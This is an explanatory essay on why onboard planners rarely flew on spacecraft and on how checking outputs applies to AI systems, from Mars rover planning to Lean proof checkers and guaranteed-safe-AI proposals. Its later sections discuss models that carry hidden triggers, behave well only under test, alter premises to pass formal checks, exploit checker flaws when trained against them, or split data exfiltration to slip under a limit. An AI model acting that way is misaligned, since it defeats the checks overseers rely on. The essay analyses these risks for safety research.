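More recent work is still at the demonstration stage. Chien describes FAME, a project to coordinate up to 50 spacecraft and other assets, which began flights in late 2024 and is due to last three years. Some of its satellites analyse their own data to choose what to observe next, and several satellites share the scheduling.

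NASA's CADRE rovers would go further, but they have not flown. NASA intends them to show that a group of suitcase-sized rovers can explore the Moon together without direct commands from Earth. They are due to travel on IM-3, a lander built by Intuitive Machines. Its launch window once extended into early 2026, but the schedule on NASA's *Moon Base* page now gives early 2027. The company's chief executive said in mid-November that it was still "laser focused" on the mission, according to Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026).

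*Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* (2025) describes what CADRE's planner has to manage. The rovers copy their maps and positions to a leader before it plans the next stretch of exploration. The planner predicts how driving and image processing will affect each rover's battery and temperature, and starts every new plan from the latest measurements. A separate electronic timer shuts the rovers down at 25 and 55 minutes past each hour, so the planner must first stop them and put them in a low-power mode.

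### Other autonomy that did fly

Narrower kinds of autonomy are much more common. When a rover drives itself around a rock, for example, people have usually decided that it should drive and where it should go. Volpe's *MER Surface Navigation* reports that the Spirit and Opportunity rovers, which landed on Mars in 2004, covered about 30% of their distance in the first 18 months with autonomous driving technologies. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance smashes autonomous driving record on Mars* (2026) reports that by late October 2024, Perseverance had driven about 90% of its distance autonomously, compared with about 6.2% for Curiosity.

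Perseverance can also choose scientific targets. A program called AEGIS ranks the rocks in camera images by features such as size, shape and brightness, then takes follow-up measurements of the highest-ranked ones. It decides where to point an instrument, but not whether the day's schedule has room for the measurement.

The drives that an AI model planned for Perseverance in December 2025 don't count as onboard planning either, because JPL used the model on the ground.

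### How fixed schedules waste time

Curiosity's operations show how a rover loses productivity without an onboard planner. In *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations*, Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2016) studied three of its science campaigns, which covered 67 sols and 849 metres of driving, and interviewed 13 members of the operations team. According to *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, the study found that activities took 28% less time on average than operators had predicted.

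Curiosity's operators had to send it a sequence with fixed start times, so an activity that ran late could overlap the next one. They therefore added a margin to each block of activities, and further time to clean up if the block exceeded its margin.

Suppose an activity takes 36 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 7 minutes. To cover nearly all cases, operators might allow 50 minutes, which is two standard deviations above the average. On average, the activity then takes 28% less time than planned, even though the allowance was reasonable.

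The waste grows with every activity because each one needs its own margin. For n such activities, with average duration μ and standard deviation σ, the two approaches need:

- **Fixed start times:** n(μ + 2σ)
- **Flexible start times:** nμ + 2σ√n

Four activities take up 200 minutes in the fixed schedule but only 172 in the flexible one. In a flexible schedule, the activities can share a margin because one that finishes early can make up for one that finishes late. The flexible schedule is also less likely to overrun. If the durations are independent and follow a bell curve, the four activities have about a 2% chance of overrunning their 172 minutes, but about a 9% chance that at least one will overrun its fixed 50-minute slot. The advantage is smaller if one cause, such as a cold morning, slows all four.

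On average, the four activities need only 144 minutes, so a rover with a fixed schedule spends 56 minutes waiting. Staying awake during that time also drains the battery, which charges only when the rover sleeps because Perseverance's power source cannot supply everything the rover uses while awake. With an onboard planner, the rover can start the next activity early or go to sleep sooner.

If time were the only limit, activities that took 72% of their planned time would leave room for 39% more activities (1/0.72 ≈ 1.39), but the gains reported for Perseverance are closer to 10%. The two figures come from different rovers and measure different things, but other limits probably explain much of the gap. Parjan and Gaines found that early in the planner's use, limits on the battery's charge forced the rover to discard about 20% of the energy it saved.

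The ground team's workload and schedule were another limit. Gaines and Doran's interviewees mentioned the effort of preparing and checking commands, the short time scientists had to study new data, and "restricted sols", when data from the rover arrives too late in the working day on Earth for the team to plan the next sol. After a drive, the team often needs pictures of the new location before it can choose targets, and a planner that only schedules activities people have already chosen doesn't remove that need.

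### Slow computers and predictable missions

Slow processors limit what an onboard planner can do. *Using Explainable Scheduling* compares Perseverance's processor, which can carry out 200 to 300 million instructions per second, with a 2016 desktop processor that can carry out more than 300 billion. The planner also gets only part of the rover's computing time, so it runs several thousand times slower than on a typical laptop.

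But slow processors don't explain why so few missions had a planner at all. Remote Agent's planner worked in 1999 using about a quarter of the flight processor's capacity. Perseverance drives itself with the same kind of computer that makes planning slow. Engineers can use a simpler algorithm on a slow processor, as they did for Perseverance, although the resulting schedules are somewhat worse.

A better explanation is that many missions are predictable. An orbiter's team can calculate months ahead when the spacecraft will pass over a crater or come into view of a ground station. If little is likely to change before the observation, a planner on Earth can do the job with a faster computer and more time. The *Ice Giants Pre-Decadal Survey Mission Study Report* (2025) notes that missions use planning tools mainly to work out geometry and constraints and to find opportunities for science. These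 are largely predictable.

The missions with onboard planners mostly fit this pattern. Earth Observing One looked for events such as volcanic eruptions, whose timing nobody could predict. Perseverance deals with varying temperatures and uncertain driving times. CADRE's rovers will have to respond to one another and to the terrain.

Curiosity lost a lot of time because its activities were unpredictable, but its team kept using fixed sequences instead of an onboard planner, and the mission was very successful. An unpredictable environment can therefore make a planner useful without making it essential.

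### Is a 10% gain worth the risk?

A project manager might reasonably refuse to risk a one-of-a-kind spacecraft for a modest improvement. Suppose a planner increases the value of a mission by a fraction g, but adds a probability q of losing the spacecraft at the start. Ignoring the planner's cost, it is worth using only if:

(1 − q)(1 + g) > 1, or q < g/(1 + g)

For a 10% gain to be worthwhile, q, the chance that the planner destroys the rover, would have to be below about 9%. By this calculation, a mission should accept a 5% chance of losing its rover, but probably no one at NASA would agree to that. The calculation leaves out the harm that a loss would do to later missions and to the people responsible. It also treats q as known, whereas a manager may have no good evidence that it is small.

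That evidence is difficult to get. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) point out in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* that nobody can fully reproduce space conditions on Earth, while testing autonomy in orbit is expensive and mistakes there can have serious consequences. This discourages agencies from flying a prototype just to test it. Managers want software that has already flown, so new software has difficulty getting a first flight.

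Development also takes a long time. According to Chien, work on Perseverance's planner began in 2016, its test campaign started in October 2021, and operators began using it in October 2023. Perseverance has been on Mars long enough to benefit from those seven years of work, but a probe with a six-month mission would gain much less from them, even if the planner were perfectly safe.

### Did operators distrust planners?

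People may reject useful automation because they don't trust it. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues describe research in which people at first expected automation to be nearly perfect and quickly lost trust when it made an error. In one study, a pilot thought a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch a system off.

That could discourage operators from using a planner that occasionally leaves out an activity for no obvious reason. But the evidence from Mars rovers doesn't suggest that operators strongly opposed the idea. When Gaines and Doran's team asked Curiosity's staff how to improve productivity, one suggestion was to let the rover add activities itself when it had spare resources. Perseverance can now do this.

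Trust may be a larger problem between organisations. For *Recommendations to Advance Space Trusted Autonomy*, Jones, Stafford and colleagues collected the views of experts from NASA, the US Air Force and Space Force, and the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates US spy satellites. They narrowed a list of 54 capability gaps to 11, and recommended sharing more information about spacecraft anomalies, improving communication and trust among developers, operators and users, and creating a safe environment for testing autonomous systems.

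The first and third recommendations would help with assurance. The second suggests that good test results are not enough if the people who have to rely on a system don't understand the evidence. But this was an exercise on what would make autonomy more useful, so it cannot show how many missions rejected a planner for lack of trust.

### Planners accepted on the ground

Planners did better on the ground, where people can inspect each plan before sending it, as one would expect if assurance were the main obstacle. The teams for Spirit and Opportunity used MAPGEN, a planning tool from NASA's Ames Research Center, to help prepare the rovers' daily activities. Mars Express used MrSPOCK, and the European comet mission Rosetta used a scheduler called ASPEN.

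The Perseverance rover is the closest comparison. *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) reports that a ground scheduler called Copilot was supporting daily operations by March 2021, within weeks of landing. Copilot scheduled the rover's heating and sleep with the same core algorithm as the onboard planner, which operators started using 31 months later.

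A companion tool, Crosscheck, helps people understand Copilot's schedules. It's usually easy to see why a scheduled activity is in the wrong place, but harder to see why another activity is missing. Suppose operators want a 30-minute picture between 10:00 and 12:00, after a drive that ends at 11:45. Either condition could be met alone, but together they leave only 15 minutes for the picture.

Crosscheck finds the problem in two stages:

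1. It reruns the scheduler with fewer of the higher-priority activities to find the earliest point at which the picture no longer fits. It halves the range each time, so it needs about four runs for an activity that is sixteenth in priority.
2. It checks the times that each constraint allows, then every pair of constraints, then every group of three, until it finds the smallest group that leaves no room for the activity.

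Here it would report that the time window and the drive conflict. Operators could then extend the window to 12:15 or schedule the drive earlier.

Some of the 31-month delay must be due to the extra assurance that software needs when nobody reviews its output, but engineers also had to make the algorithm work on a slow processor, connect it to the rover's other software and change how the operations team prepared plans. Copilot was also easier to replace, because fixing a ground tool doesn't require changing the rover.

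Human review also didn't guarantee that a mission would use a planner. *Using Explainable Scheduling* says that Spirit and Opportunity's mission was the only earlier NASA rover mission with automated scheduling of this kind, so Curiosity's team built its schedules by hand. People could have checked a planner's output before uplink, so safety in flight can't explain why the team did without one on the ground. Preparing Curiosity's sequences could take more than nine hours, and Perseverance's designers hoped to cut that to five.

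### Why agencies paid for other kinds of autonomy

Landing software is probably the best counterexample to the assurance explanation. A spacecraft landing on Mars has to control itself and has no fallback state, so a serious mistake will probably end the mission. Engineers still developed and tested the software because there was no other way to land.

Autonomous driving was less essential, but it had a clear benefit. Volpe says Spirit reached a range of hills 50% faster because of it. Stopping is also an obvious response to many of the problems a rover has while driving. A general planner affects power, heating, communication and every instrument, so engineers have more interactions to test. Its benefit is often a modest amount of extra time.

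Mission teams are more likely to pay for autonomy they need to complete a mission than for autonomy that would improve it. One example is Endurance, a proposed lunar rover that would have to travel with little or no human help. According to the *Endurance Science Workshop 2023 Final Report* (2025), the mission requires autonomous driving but not software that chooses scientific observations, even though US planetary scientists had named such software as a key technology to develop.

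Earth Observing One (EO-1) is harder for the assurance explanation to account for. If a lack of flight experience had been the main problem, 13 years of operation should have led many other missions to use the same software. IPEX used it, but few others did. Some of the EO-1 engineers, including Steve Chien, Gregg Rabideau and Daniel Tran, later worked on Perseverance's planner, so the experience was not lost.

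Each spacecraft needs its own domain model, so much of the evidence from one mission doesn't apply to the next. EO-1's success therefore reduced the work of assurance on later missions less than its long record suggests.

However, that doesn't explain why planners didn't become common on small, inexpensive satellites, since their owners can often accept more risk and IPEX had shown that testing could be simpler. A likely reason is that a satellite near Earth can receive new instructions often enough for a ground planner to handle most changes. Avoiding a few hours' delay is valuable when observing an eruption but makes little difference to a routine map.

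On balance, the evidence suggests that whether a mission considers a planner usually depends on whether it needs one, while the cost of assurance affects how much authority the planner gets and how long it takes to reach flight. The sample is small, though, and missions rarely publish their reasons for leaving software out. The assurance explanation would be much stronger if internal design reviews showed that several projects wanted a planner but rejected it because of testing costs.

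Demand may also increase. The *Ice Giants* report argues that more frequent missions are straining the antennas NASA uses to communicate with distant spacecraft, and that onboard autonomy could reduce the work on the ground. *Application of Formal Methods to Design and Verification of Autonomous Space Systems* (Badger, 2026) describes autonomous control of complex, safety-critical spacecraft as a significant technology gap for human missions to Mars. A crewed vehicle far from Earth might need that control.

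### Why didn't a plan checker open the way?

An onboard plan checker should make a planner easier to approve, and Remote Agent's engineers already had a checker for ground tests in the late 1990s. The published accounts of these missions don't explain why checkers never became a standard part of onboard planners, so the reasons below are inferences.

First, a checker would have removed only part of the testing work. Remote Agent's testers spent most of their diagnosis time on cases where the planner produced no plan. Even if an onboard checker had eliminated all the work on incorrect plans, it would have saved only about a fifth to a quarter of the total diagnosis time. Engineers would still have needed to show that the planner produced useful plans in time, and to test both the checker and the software that responded when it rejected a plan.

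Another likely reason is that spacecraft such as Perseverance already had protection against many harmful commands. A plan checker could give an earlier warning, but a project manager would have to decide whether that was worth adding another piece of flight software. CADRE's hardware timer provides similar protection by limiting how long a rover can run, regardless of the plan.

A checker also needs a precise set of requirements that engineers trust more than the planner's own model. Writing these requirements takes work even if the checking program is simple, and a mission with only one planner has to do all of that work itself. Because few missions had planners, nobody had much reason to build a reusable checker for them. A reusable checker might have made planners easier to approve, but predictable missions still would not have needed them.

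The Gateway, a lunar space station designed for autonomous control, may test a related approach. Badger says its engineers built "assume-guarantee contracts" into the design, which state what each part of the software needs from the others and what it must provide in return. They also plan to use model checking while the station is operating to understand how it will respond to commands from the ground. That would let them examine particular commands as they arise, instead of relying only on tests done before launch.

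## Does the same reasoning apply to the outputs of AI systems?

The same reasoning applies to an AI system's output if people can write down what makes the output acceptable and a program can test whether the output meets those criteria. Mathematical proofs and plans in a formal language such as PDDL meet both conditions. Many other tasks people give AI systems meet neither.

Checking outputs is especially attractive for AI systems because nobody knows how to verify the systems directly. Most are language models, neural networks that learn from text to predict what comes next. Training sets a network's billions of numbers, and engineers can't extract a domain model from them to compare with the flight rules.

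### A language model plans a drive on Mars

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later on routes that an AI model had planned. JPL ran the demonstration with the AI company Anthropic, using its Claude models, though neither organisation says which version. Human drivers usually study the terrain and sketch a route as a series of waypoints, places where the rover starts following new instructions.

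For these drives, Claude worked from orbital photographs and slope data. It identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then laid out a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how the model assembled the path from ten-metre segments, reviewed the result and suggested revisions. Claude also wrote the rover's commands, in a language engineers had developed for Spirit and Opportunity.

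The engineers ran the commands through a simulation that they use every day. It modelled more than 500,000 variables to confirm that the commands were compatible with the flight software, predict the rover's positions and look for hazards. The rover's drivers also reviewed the route and made minor changes. Ground-level photographs, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided that part of the route more precisely.

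Nobody had verified the planner, so the case for sending its commands rested on these checks and on the rover's ability to steer around obstacles between waypoints. The simulation alone might not have been enough, because a route can pass a simulation and still be dangerous if the simulated terrain omits a patch of soft sand, just as a plan can pass a check that uses the wrong heating time. Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude's original route through the corridor was unsafe, but the people who changed it had information that the model lacked.

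The engineers estimate that the method will halve the time they spend planning routes. But two successful drives are very little evidence about how often the model plans a bad route. They rule out only failure rates above about 78%, by the same calculation as for passed tests.

### Language models against conventional planners

Planning competitions give better evidence because researchers can check hundreds of plans automatically. Earlier studies found that language models could not reliably solve even simple planning problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested newer models on eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. They generated 45 new problems in each domain to reduce the risk that a model had seen the answers in training.

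One domain involves rearranging stacks of blocks. Its problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in a popular earlier test, and could need more than 1,000 steps.

Each model received the problem in PDDL, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, and could not use other software. A problem counted as solved only if VAL accepted the plan. Three conventional planners had 30 minutes for each problem. Corrêa and colleagues then repeated the test after replacing names such as "truck" and "drive" with random strings, which makes no difference to a conventional planner.

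| System | Type | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Conventional planner | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Language model | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | Conventional planner | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | Conventional planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Language model | 157 | 93 |
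| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Language model | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, beat the best conventional planner, and it did nearly as well when random names replaced the meaningful ones. It sometimes recognised a familiar domain despite the random names, so past exposure may have helped. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems than with meaningful names.

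The best model failed to produce a valid plan for almost a third of the problems. It did worst in the domains most like space operations and those most like puzzles with many dead ends. In Rovers, which is based on planetary exploration, it solved 16 of 45 problems, while LAMA solved 34. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what is now possible. None of the problems involved durations or quantities such as battery charge.

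A plan with several hundred steps may contain one mistake that no reader would notice. VAL would reject that plan, so the user would get no plan instead of a bad one. The model and checker together are sound as long as VAL is correct, but they often return no plan.

### Generating plans or guiding a search

Engineers can go further and let the model try again. In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a design of this kind called LLM-Modulo:

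1. The model proposes a plan.
2. One or more checkers test it.
3. If the plan fails, the model receives a report of the errors and proposes another.
4. The loop ends when a plan passes or the attempts run out.

Repeated attempts can make an unreliable model useful, but they also require a more accurate checker. Suppose only 1 in 100 of a model's plans is valid, and the checker accepts every valid plan but also 1 in 1,000 invalid ones. Out of 100,000 plans, it accepts 1,000 valid ones and 99 invalid ones, so about 9% of the accepted plans are invalid. If half of the model's plans were valid, that share would fall to 0.1%.

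In another design, the model writes a heuristic instead of a plan, and a conventional search program uses the heuristic to decide which actions to try first. Corrêa and colleagues cite their own earlier work in which language models wrote such heuristics as Python code. LeanPlan takes the same approach but also requires the AI agent to prove that its heuristic never overestimates.

The search program applies only actions that the domain model allows. If the heuristic highly ranks taking an image with a cold camera, the program still can't add that action to the plan, because its conditions don't hold. A bad heuristic can therefore waste time but can't produce an invalid plan, provided that engineers stop the AI model's code from interfering with the rest of the program. If the search also keeps every untried option, it will eventually find a plan whenever one exists. A loop that relies on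 the AI model's proposals isn't guaranteed to find one.

The second design is much more practical for a spacecraft. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory, about 250,000 times what Perseverance's planner uses. If the model only writes a heuristic, it can do that on Earth before launch, and the spacecraft needs to carry only the search program and the heuristic. But this works only for problems that somebody has already described in a formal domain model, whereas Claude started from photographs when it planned a route on Mars.

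### Proofs that a computer can check

The case for relying on output checks is strongest in mathematics. The kernel, the core program of a proof assistant such as Lean, can check every step of a formal proof, no matter how much work it took to find.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an AI model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

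About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. The three withdrawn manuscripts had none. This is weak evidence that machine checking works, because one error caused all three withdrawals. About 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so an error in a randomly chosen manuscript would probably have been in an unchecked one.

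The better argument is that the kernel would have rejected a formal proof containing the same false step. People also could not have done this check quickly, since nobody can carefully read hundreds of research papers in a day.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper.

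Xena illustrates the problem with Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is to say that the equation fails for all "natural numbers" a, b and c. That statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose somebody requires the numbers to be positive but also requires c to be smaller than a. Then cⁿ is smaller than aⁿ, so it can't equal aⁿ + bⁿ. A few lines of Lean would prove this, and the kernel would rightly accept them, but they wouldn't prove Fermat's theorem.

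An expert can spot either error in a two-line statement, but other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, whose statement relies on about 5,600 such lines. Nobody seems to have checked them all. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. This is good evidence against mistakes like the zero in Fermat's theorem, but much weaker evidence against mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove.

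Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 (13%) have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code proved the main result.

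Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that when an AI model translates a written proof into Lean, it can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They show that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written one. A successful check therefore doesn't show that the written argument is correct.

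This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, as long as the formal statement is right. They don't have to trust the written proof, just as they don't have to trust the planner when a checker tests its plan. It does matter to mathematicians who want to understand the result or reuse a step from the written proof. Bastounis and colleagues also show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This limits what an automatic translator can guarantee for every text, but an expert can still check a particular statement.

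### When the proof checker has a bug

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that passed two proof checkers but was wrong. The conjecture holds that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd.

In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains how the false proof got through. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. A separate checker called nanoda did check that part, but the version in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug. The proof happened to trigger both bugs, so both checkers accepted it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a reduced version of the error.

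*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) took the incident as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers. Paulson, who works on proof assistants, knew of no case in which such a checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. But when OpenAI helped Lean's developers search for more bugs in the kernel, nanoda caught every one they found. Independent checkers therefore seem useful against most bugs. They protect less well against a system that searches for a proof both checkers will accept, because it can find the rare case where their faults overlap.

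Lean's developers have since added a checker with its own proof of correctness. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes this checker, con-leche. Claude models wrote it and proved it consistent under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof shows that con-leche can't accept a proof of a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is itself consistent. When checking Lean's main mathematics library, con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

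Con-leche still depends on the compiler that turns it into a running program. To reduce the risk from compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate it into a second programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A bug would have to affect both versions in the same way to let a false proof through. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that mathematicians used con-leche in November, when an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared.

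### Extending the idea to AI safety

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building safety guarantees for AI systems in general from similar parts:

- **a world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- **a safety specification**, which defines the acceptable effects
- **a verifier**, which produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model

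In the battery plan, the world model would include the 20 Wh that a transmission uses, the specification would require more than 30 Wh at all times, and the verifier would be the plan checker. The proposal is more ambitious than a plan checker, though, because the world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, preferably with cautious estimates. The evidence may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

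Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for powerful AI. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone training a model can plant a hidden trigger that is extremely hard to detect from outside. A model might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Even without such deception, relying on test results means assuming that future inputs will resemble the tested ones, and widespread use of AI may itself create new situations.

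Two critics doubt that the proposal would do much better. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that people should be extremely sceptical of promises of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term, because of practical limits that engineers have known about for decades. Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the real world, and would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

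As with plan checking, checking an AI system's outputs instead of the system itself helps only if modelling the effects of those outputs is easier than examining the system. Modelling a battery is easier, because engineers can measure how much power a transmitter uses. For an AI system that advises millions of people, a world model would have to predict what those people do with the advice, which may be harder than examining the AI system. The critics' case is therefore strong for open-ended systems and much weaker for narrow ones.

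Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer this by noting that a world model can allow for a wide range of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen. They also point out that testing works worst when an adversary is looking for failures, because the adversary may be better at finding them than the testers. Dickson's argument concerns the near term, so it doesn't rule out progress as AI makes proofs easier to produce.

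### How the British programme changed course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally directed, with £59 million. The programme's first plan, from early 2024, was to demonstrate useful AI under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", which is similar to a plan checker between a planner and an executive.

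The programme has since scaled back its ambitions for governing AI and raised its ambitions for tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved so quickly that there was little reason to fund specialised ones. ARIA moved £18 million from specialised models to software for writing and checking proofs. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It also cancelled a planned second round of projects on systems that control physical equipment, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

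Neither reason is an admission that the critics were right about world models, but the new targets are easier to specify than the old ones. One early candidate was a formally verified firewall for connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. Engineers can define which messages a firewall should let through far more precisely than they can define harm to society.

Other researchers are still interested in the broader idea. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, but says that verification can't remove every risk.

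### Tasks without a written specification

Engineers can write flight rules because much of what would damage a spacecraft can be expressed in terms of temperature, charge, angle and time. It is harder to write rules that check whether an AI model's 200-word summary of a long report is fair. A program can count the words and confirm that every figure in the summary appears in the report, but a summary that leaves out the report's most important reservation would pass both tests. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" and "cause" are also hard to define formally, although researchers have proposed definitions.

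An incomplete specification can still be useful. The rule "Never point the camera at the Sun" protects the camera without defining a good photograph. Similarly, a company can restrict an AI agent to approved computer systems without defining good work. *AI Security Priorities* gives this restriction and limits on the data that leaves a system as examples of what formal verification could ensure. Such rules prevent particular kinds of damage but don't check the quality of the work.

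AI models can also help people write specifications. Ammann expects trust to depend more on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, and the programme is funding tools that would help people state their goals and find hidden assumptions. But a model may translate those goals wrongly. For example, somebody might write "every probe with a heater survived" and ask whether a surviving probe must have had a heater. The answer is no, because probes without heaters may have survived too. If the model reverses the statement into "every probe that survived had a heater", a proof checker will confirm the wrong answer.

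*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) looked for similar errors in two models' work on 303 logic problems. It found cases in which models changed a premise or replaced one property with another. The evidence on how often this happens is limited, because the analysis covered only 29 unfaithful errors and used another language model as a judge, which missed some cases. But these cases show why a valid proof is not evidence of a faithful translation.

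People can judge what a program can't, as the rover's drivers did. The drivers had only two routes to check, but checking every answer from a widely used AI system would be impractical. If people read only a sample, they are again estimating how the system behaves in general.

### A model that learns to pass the check

A language model, unlike a conventional planner, can adapt to its checker. During training, developers may reward a model whenever its output passes an automatic check. The model then becomes better at passing the check, which is useful only to the extent that the check captures what the developers want.

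Suppose a checker calculates a spacecraft's angle to the Sun once a minute during a turn. A planner developed without the checker might occasionally choose a turn that points the spacecraft too close to the Sun between two samples. If developers instead train a planner by rewarding fast turns that pass the check, and the fastest turn often points too close to the Sun, the planner can earn a higher reward by doing so between samples. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training favours whatever earns the reward.

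Littlewood and Rushby's limit, 1 in 100,000 in the earlier example, holds only if the planner is no more likely to fail when the checker is imperfect. Training the planner against the checker breaks that condition. In the worst case, whenever the checker has a flaw, the planner learns to exploit it on almost every request, and the limit rises to nearly 1 in 100.

One reply is that a good proof checker is much harder to exploit than a set of tests. A program can pass ten tests by storing the ten expected answers, but storing answers doesn't help prove that the program works for every input. ARIA gives this as a reason to train models on tasks with proofs. Breitner, who works on bugs in Lean, has not seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless somebody had asked it to. That is reassuring, but it is evidence only about behaviour people have noticed so far. A sound checker also doesn't prevent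 a model from exploiting a poor specification.

Developers can also keep a second check out of training. If a model's outputs pass the training check 99% of the time but an independent one only 80% of the time, the model has probably learned to pass the first check in ways that have little to do with the task. The comparison works only while the second check stays separate, because that check gradually becomes another target once developers start choosing models by their results on it.

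### Harm spread over many outputs

Some harm appears only when many acceptable outputs are combined. Similarly, Perseverance's controller can approve an activity that leaves too little charge for a later one, but checking the whole plan solves this problem. AI systems often have no plan that covers all their outputs, which may go to different people over months.

Suppose a company's security rule blocks an AI agent from sending more than 100 megabytes out of the company at once. The agent could still send out 100 gigabytes by sending 50 megabytes 2,000 times. The company can fix this by limiting the running total, much as a plan checker tracks a battery's charge. This works for any harm that people can measure.

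Other cumulative harms are harder to measure. An AI system might write thousands of accurate news summaries that all leave out the same side's best argument, and there might be a good reason for each omission. A checker would have to compare summaries over time to detect the pattern, and would also need a way to judge its effect on readers to decide whether it was harmful.

Dalrymple and colleagues try to solve this by requiring the world model to include all relevant future effects. The world model is the right place to handle those effects, but they are still hard to predict. A rover can measure its battery charge before each new plan, so errors in yesterday's prediction need not carry over to today. Nobody has a comparable measurement of what millions of readers believe, or of how much an AI system has changed their beliefs.

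The number of outputs matters even when each one is independent. A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 may be acceptable for a spacecraft's planner and checker, but an AI service with the same rate would release 10,000 unsafe outputs in a billion requests. Its developers would need a far more reliable check, or have to restrict the system to tasks where a single bad output does little damage.
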